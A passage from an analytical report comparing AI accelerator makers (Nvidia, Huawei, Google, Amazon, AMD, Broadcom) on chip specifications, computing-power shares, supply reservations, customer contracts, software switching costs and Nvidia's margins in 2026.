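Another common comparison is telecoms equipment, where Huawei overtook Western companies. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, argues that Huawei's rivals, such as Nortel and Ericsson, never had the investment that Nvidia and TSMC now receive. Huawei could also use foreign chips and factories at the time. McGuire accepts that China is very good at replacing foreign suppliers, but thinks EUV machines may be the hardest product in the world to replace.

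Protected demand could eventually help with those machines too. Huawei works with about two thousand companies across the chip supply chain and about thirty organisations developing advanced lithography, according to American Affairs, a policy journal. Before the controls, SMIC had little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese machine when it could buy a better one from ASML. Now it has few alternatives. If Chinese toolmakers can supply SMIC with enough good machines, Huawei's factories will be able to expand as China's solar and older chip factories did, though the toolmakers are unlikely to manage this for EUV before 2030.

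## Nvidia against rivals that share its suppliers

Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom can buy the manufacturing and memory that export controls deny to Huawei, so Nvidia's lead over Huawei is weak evidence of how long it can stay ahead of these four companies.

Google designs chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium. Each company uses its own chips in its data centres and rents them to others. AMD, like Nvidia, sells graphics processors. Broadcom helps Google, OpenAI, Meta and others turn their designs into working chips, and also sells networking equipment.

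### What the rivals can buy too

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD use the same few suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC makes and packages the dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC makes close to 99% of the custom AI server chips shipped by the ten largest companies in that market, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025).

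Nvidia hasn't always used the newest manufacturing process. Epoch AI notes that Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process while Nvidia's Blackwell was still on an older one. Nvidia made the same move with its next generation, Rubin. TSMC's advantage over SMIC in transistor density therefore helps all three companies against Huawei, but gives Nvidia no lasting edge over Google or AMD.

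### Current chips compared

The speeds below are peaks in quadrillions of operations per second. The last column divides each by the Ascend 950's speed in the same format. The figures for Google's and AMD's newest chips come from *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* (Tom's Hardware), and those for Ironwood, Google's seventh TPU, come from *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Trainium3 row uses Amazon's specifications. Rubin's bandwidth is the 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia now lists, rather than the 22 TB/s in Tom's Hardware's comparison.

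| Chip | Available | Peak speed | Memory | Multiple of Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 (FP8) | 288 GB at 8 TB/s | 5 |
| Google Ironwood | November 2025 (preview) | 4.6 (FP8) | 192 GB at 7.4 TB/s | 4.6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 (FP8) | 144 GB at 4.9 TB/s | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35 (FP4) | 288 GB at 19.2 TB/s | 17.5 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 40 (FP4) | 432 GB of HBM4 | 20 |
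| Google TPU 8t (training) | 2026 | 12.6 (FP4) | 216 GB at 6.5 TB/s | 6.3 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 2026 | 10.1 (FP4) | 288 GB at 8.6 TB/s | 5.1 |

On paper, AMD has no lag, since its MI455X is slightly faster than Nvidia's Rubin and has 50% more memory. Google is about a year behind. Its Ironwood chip matched the speed of Nvidia's B200 about a year after the B200's release, and its TPU 8t comes close to the B300, which came out in 2025. Amazon is one to three years behind, since its Trainium3 falls between the H100 and the B200. By the same method, Huawei was four to six years behind when its Ascend 950 launched.

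Rubin is 2.8 times as fast as the TPU 8t, although TSMC makes both on 3-nanometre processes. The difference has to come from Nvidia's design, the amount of silicon in the chip and the power it draws. Some of it also comes from Google's choice to keep the older HBM3E memory, apparently to raise yields and lower the cost of each chip.

Peak speed understates Blackwell's advantage over older chips in some kinds of inference. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent works with a very long context. A GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's rack system) scores eight times as high as an H200, though its FP8 speed is only 2.5 times as high. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for this work but only 50% of its peak computing power. Ironwood provided about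 14% of the capacity. But the index leaves out software, and in a check with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half of its predicted throughput.

The comparison changes when price is included. SemiAnalysis found that Google's Ironwood TPU delivers up to 50% more inference performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. A November 2026 JPMorgan report, summarised in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, found that TPUs also compared well with the GB300 at most tested speeds when running one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

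Nvidia's high profit margin helps slower chips compete on price. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, roughly 20 percentage points more than its nearest rivals, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. A chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $40,000 at Nvidia's margin and about $22,000 at a rival's 55% margin. At those prices, the rival's chip would need only 56% of the performance of Nvidia's to offer the same performance per dollar.

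### Networking and reserved capacity

Nvidia's fast links between chips were once a clear advantage, but its rivals now sell large systems of linked chips too. AMD's Helios joins 72 chips, as Nvidia's rack does, and Amazon's Trainium3 servers join up to 144, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google can put 9,600 TPU 8t chips in one pod, which together match the FP4 computing power of 48 of Nvidia's Rubin racks, although links between distant chips are slower than those inside a rack.

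Nvidia's largest advantage over these rivals may be the supply it has already reserved. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026, and that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together spent $52 billion on chip components in all of 2025. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, and memory has become more expensive, but Nvidia has clearly reserved far more than it recently used.

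Reservations matter because a rival with a good chip design still needs supplies to make the chip. HBM suppliers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. But Broadcom has contracts too. It said in March 2026 that it had secured enough supply, including HBM, to meet its customers' demand until at least 2028 (Techzine's *Broadcom*). Nvidia's advantage is also temporary, since 93% of its commitments fall due by January 2029 and it will then have to outbid its rivals again.

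### Shares of computing power

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing power that the major designers ship. The latest full set that Hindustan Times gives is for April to June 2026:

| Designer | Share | Multiple of Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | 20 |
| Google | 25.4% | 8 |
| Amazon | 4.6% | 1.4 |
| AMD | 4.1% | 1.3 |
| Huawei | 3.2% | 1 |

AMD's small share shows that a chipmaker needs volume as well as fast chips. AMD's chips were far faster than Huawei's, but it shipped only slightly more total computing power because it shipped fewer of them. This was before AMD launched the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X.

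Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the shares on peak 8-bit speed and describes the Amazon estimates as the least certain. The shares leave out smaller designers.

Google's output is growing quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. These are probably Broadcom's financial quarters. If so, the third quarter ended around the start of August, and the table already reflects much of the increase.

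The rivals seem to have kept gaining slightly in the autumn, judging by revenue. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 21% in the quarter to October. Broadcom forecast 30% growth in AI chip revenue for about the same period, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. Nvidia's share of computing power could still have risen, because each Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s and each Ironwood as 2.3.

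Mint gives Nvidia a much larger share of the accelerator market, roughly 90%, and The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia’s AI chip supremacy* puts it at 92%. These figures probably measure sales revenue, which gives more weight to expensive chips and can miss those that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Epoch AI's 62.5% is more useful for judging who supplies the world's computing power.

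### Who has promised to buy what

The largest AI developers have signed contracts for several kinds of chip.

| Customer | Supplier | Commitment | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud capacity, including TPUs |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | Cloud capacity, including Trainium |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | 5 gigawatts from 2027 | TPUs |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Nvidia |
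| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts by 2029 | OpenAI's own design |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts | AMD |
| Meta | Broadcom | 3 gigawatts through 2028 | Meta's own design |

The Google and Amazon minimums are from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX figure is from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The Broadcom figures are from its earnings call transcript, published by VectorShift. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* reports the AMD deal and an earlier filing that put Anthropic's new TPU capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts.

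The contracts differ in how firmly they bind the customer. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) says Anthropic must pay for about 80% of its commitments whether or not it uses the capacity, but can largely cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic needs less computing power than it expects, it may drop that deal's Nvidia chips first. OpenAI's deal with Broadcom is also less firm than its headline figure suggests, because Broadcom described only 1.3 gigawatts, due in 2027, as a contractual commitment.

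By JPMorgan's count, Nvidia had more than 80% of the leading AI developers' computing deals in 2023–2025 but has only 39% of their deals for future capacity. This drop is the strongest evidence that Nvidia's position is weakening, though it covers only a handful of customers, and many of the chips won't arrive for years. Google's TPUs have benefited most. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments are tied to TPUs, and that OpenAI said in October that it planned to buy some.

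### What it costs to leave CUDA

Very large customers can afford to leave Nvidia. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 10% saving from using several kinds of chip would pay for more than 2,000 engineers at $1 million a year each. The same percentage would save a start-up with a computing bill of $5 million a year only $500,000, half the pay of one such engineer.

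Google shows that a company can work at the frontier without depending on CUDA. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

Switching from Nvidia also seems to be getting easier for smaller companies. One AI developer told JPMorgan that getting models to run on AMD's chips now took three days, down from six to twelve months a year earlier, because newer AI models did the engineering. This is one customer's account, and a model that runs after three days may still need weeks of tuning. Executives who spoke to The Information still saw TPUs as a secondary option rather than a full replacement for Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Rival Chipmakers Reportedly Chip Away At Nvidia Customers Since Jensen Huang’s Exit*.

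A customer may benefit from an alternative to Nvidia's chips without using it. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch.

Lenders still value Nvidia's wider user base. If a company leasing chips stops paying, the owner has to find another customer, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA thinks this is riskier with TPUs because fewer companies can use them (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*). Broadcom therefore accepted a potential liability of about $43 billion in a $63 billion deal to lease TPU equipment to Anthropic, or 68% of the deal. Nvidia has said it would cover up to 25% of such deals.

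Switching away from Nvidia is harder for Chinese companies than for Anthropic. US export controls apply to any sufficiently powerful chip, so a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia can't simply switch to TPUs or AMD. It has to use a slower Chinese chip that may take months to arrive. It also has to move all its work, including its largest training runs, whereas Anthropic can move the work that transfers easily and leave the rest on Nvidia.

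AI-written code makes it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to those of AMD, Google or Huawei, but it helps AMD and Google more because software was one of the main obstacles to using their chips. Huawei would still be short of memory and advanced manufacturing even if its software were as good as CUDA.

### How secure Nvidia's position is

Nvidia is still growing fast despite the competition. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier, and it says customers want more than it can supply. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year. Even Google offers its cloud customers Rubin systems alongside its own TPUs. Many buyers will take whatever chips they can get during a shortage, so Nvidia's reserved supply should protect its sales for at least two years.

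The same shortage makes the sales figures harder to interpret. If customers buy Nvidia because nobody else has enough chips, some will switch to rivals when supply improves. Google plans to make up to 15 million AI chips by 2028, about as many as Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026). Those chips would still provide less total computing power than Nvidia's if each one remained much slower.

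The share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. Sales to them rose 71%, while sales to all other data-centre customers nearly tripled. Hyperscalers with their own chips may be meeting more of their needs themselves, or smaller cloud companies may simply be growing faster.

Nvidia also finances some of the demand from its newer customers. It could owe up to $118 billion under guarantees, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. JPMorgan found that Nvidia had spent 58% of its operating cash flow over three quarters on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. If AI companies struggled to pay their bills, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover their debts at the same time.

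Competition could reduce Nvidia's profits before it reduces its market share. With a 75% margin, Nvidia could cut prices by more than 40% and still match its nearest rivals' margins. An analyst asked Kress in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and she largely avoided the question. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter, but it attributes the drop to higher component costs and plans to raise prices next year.
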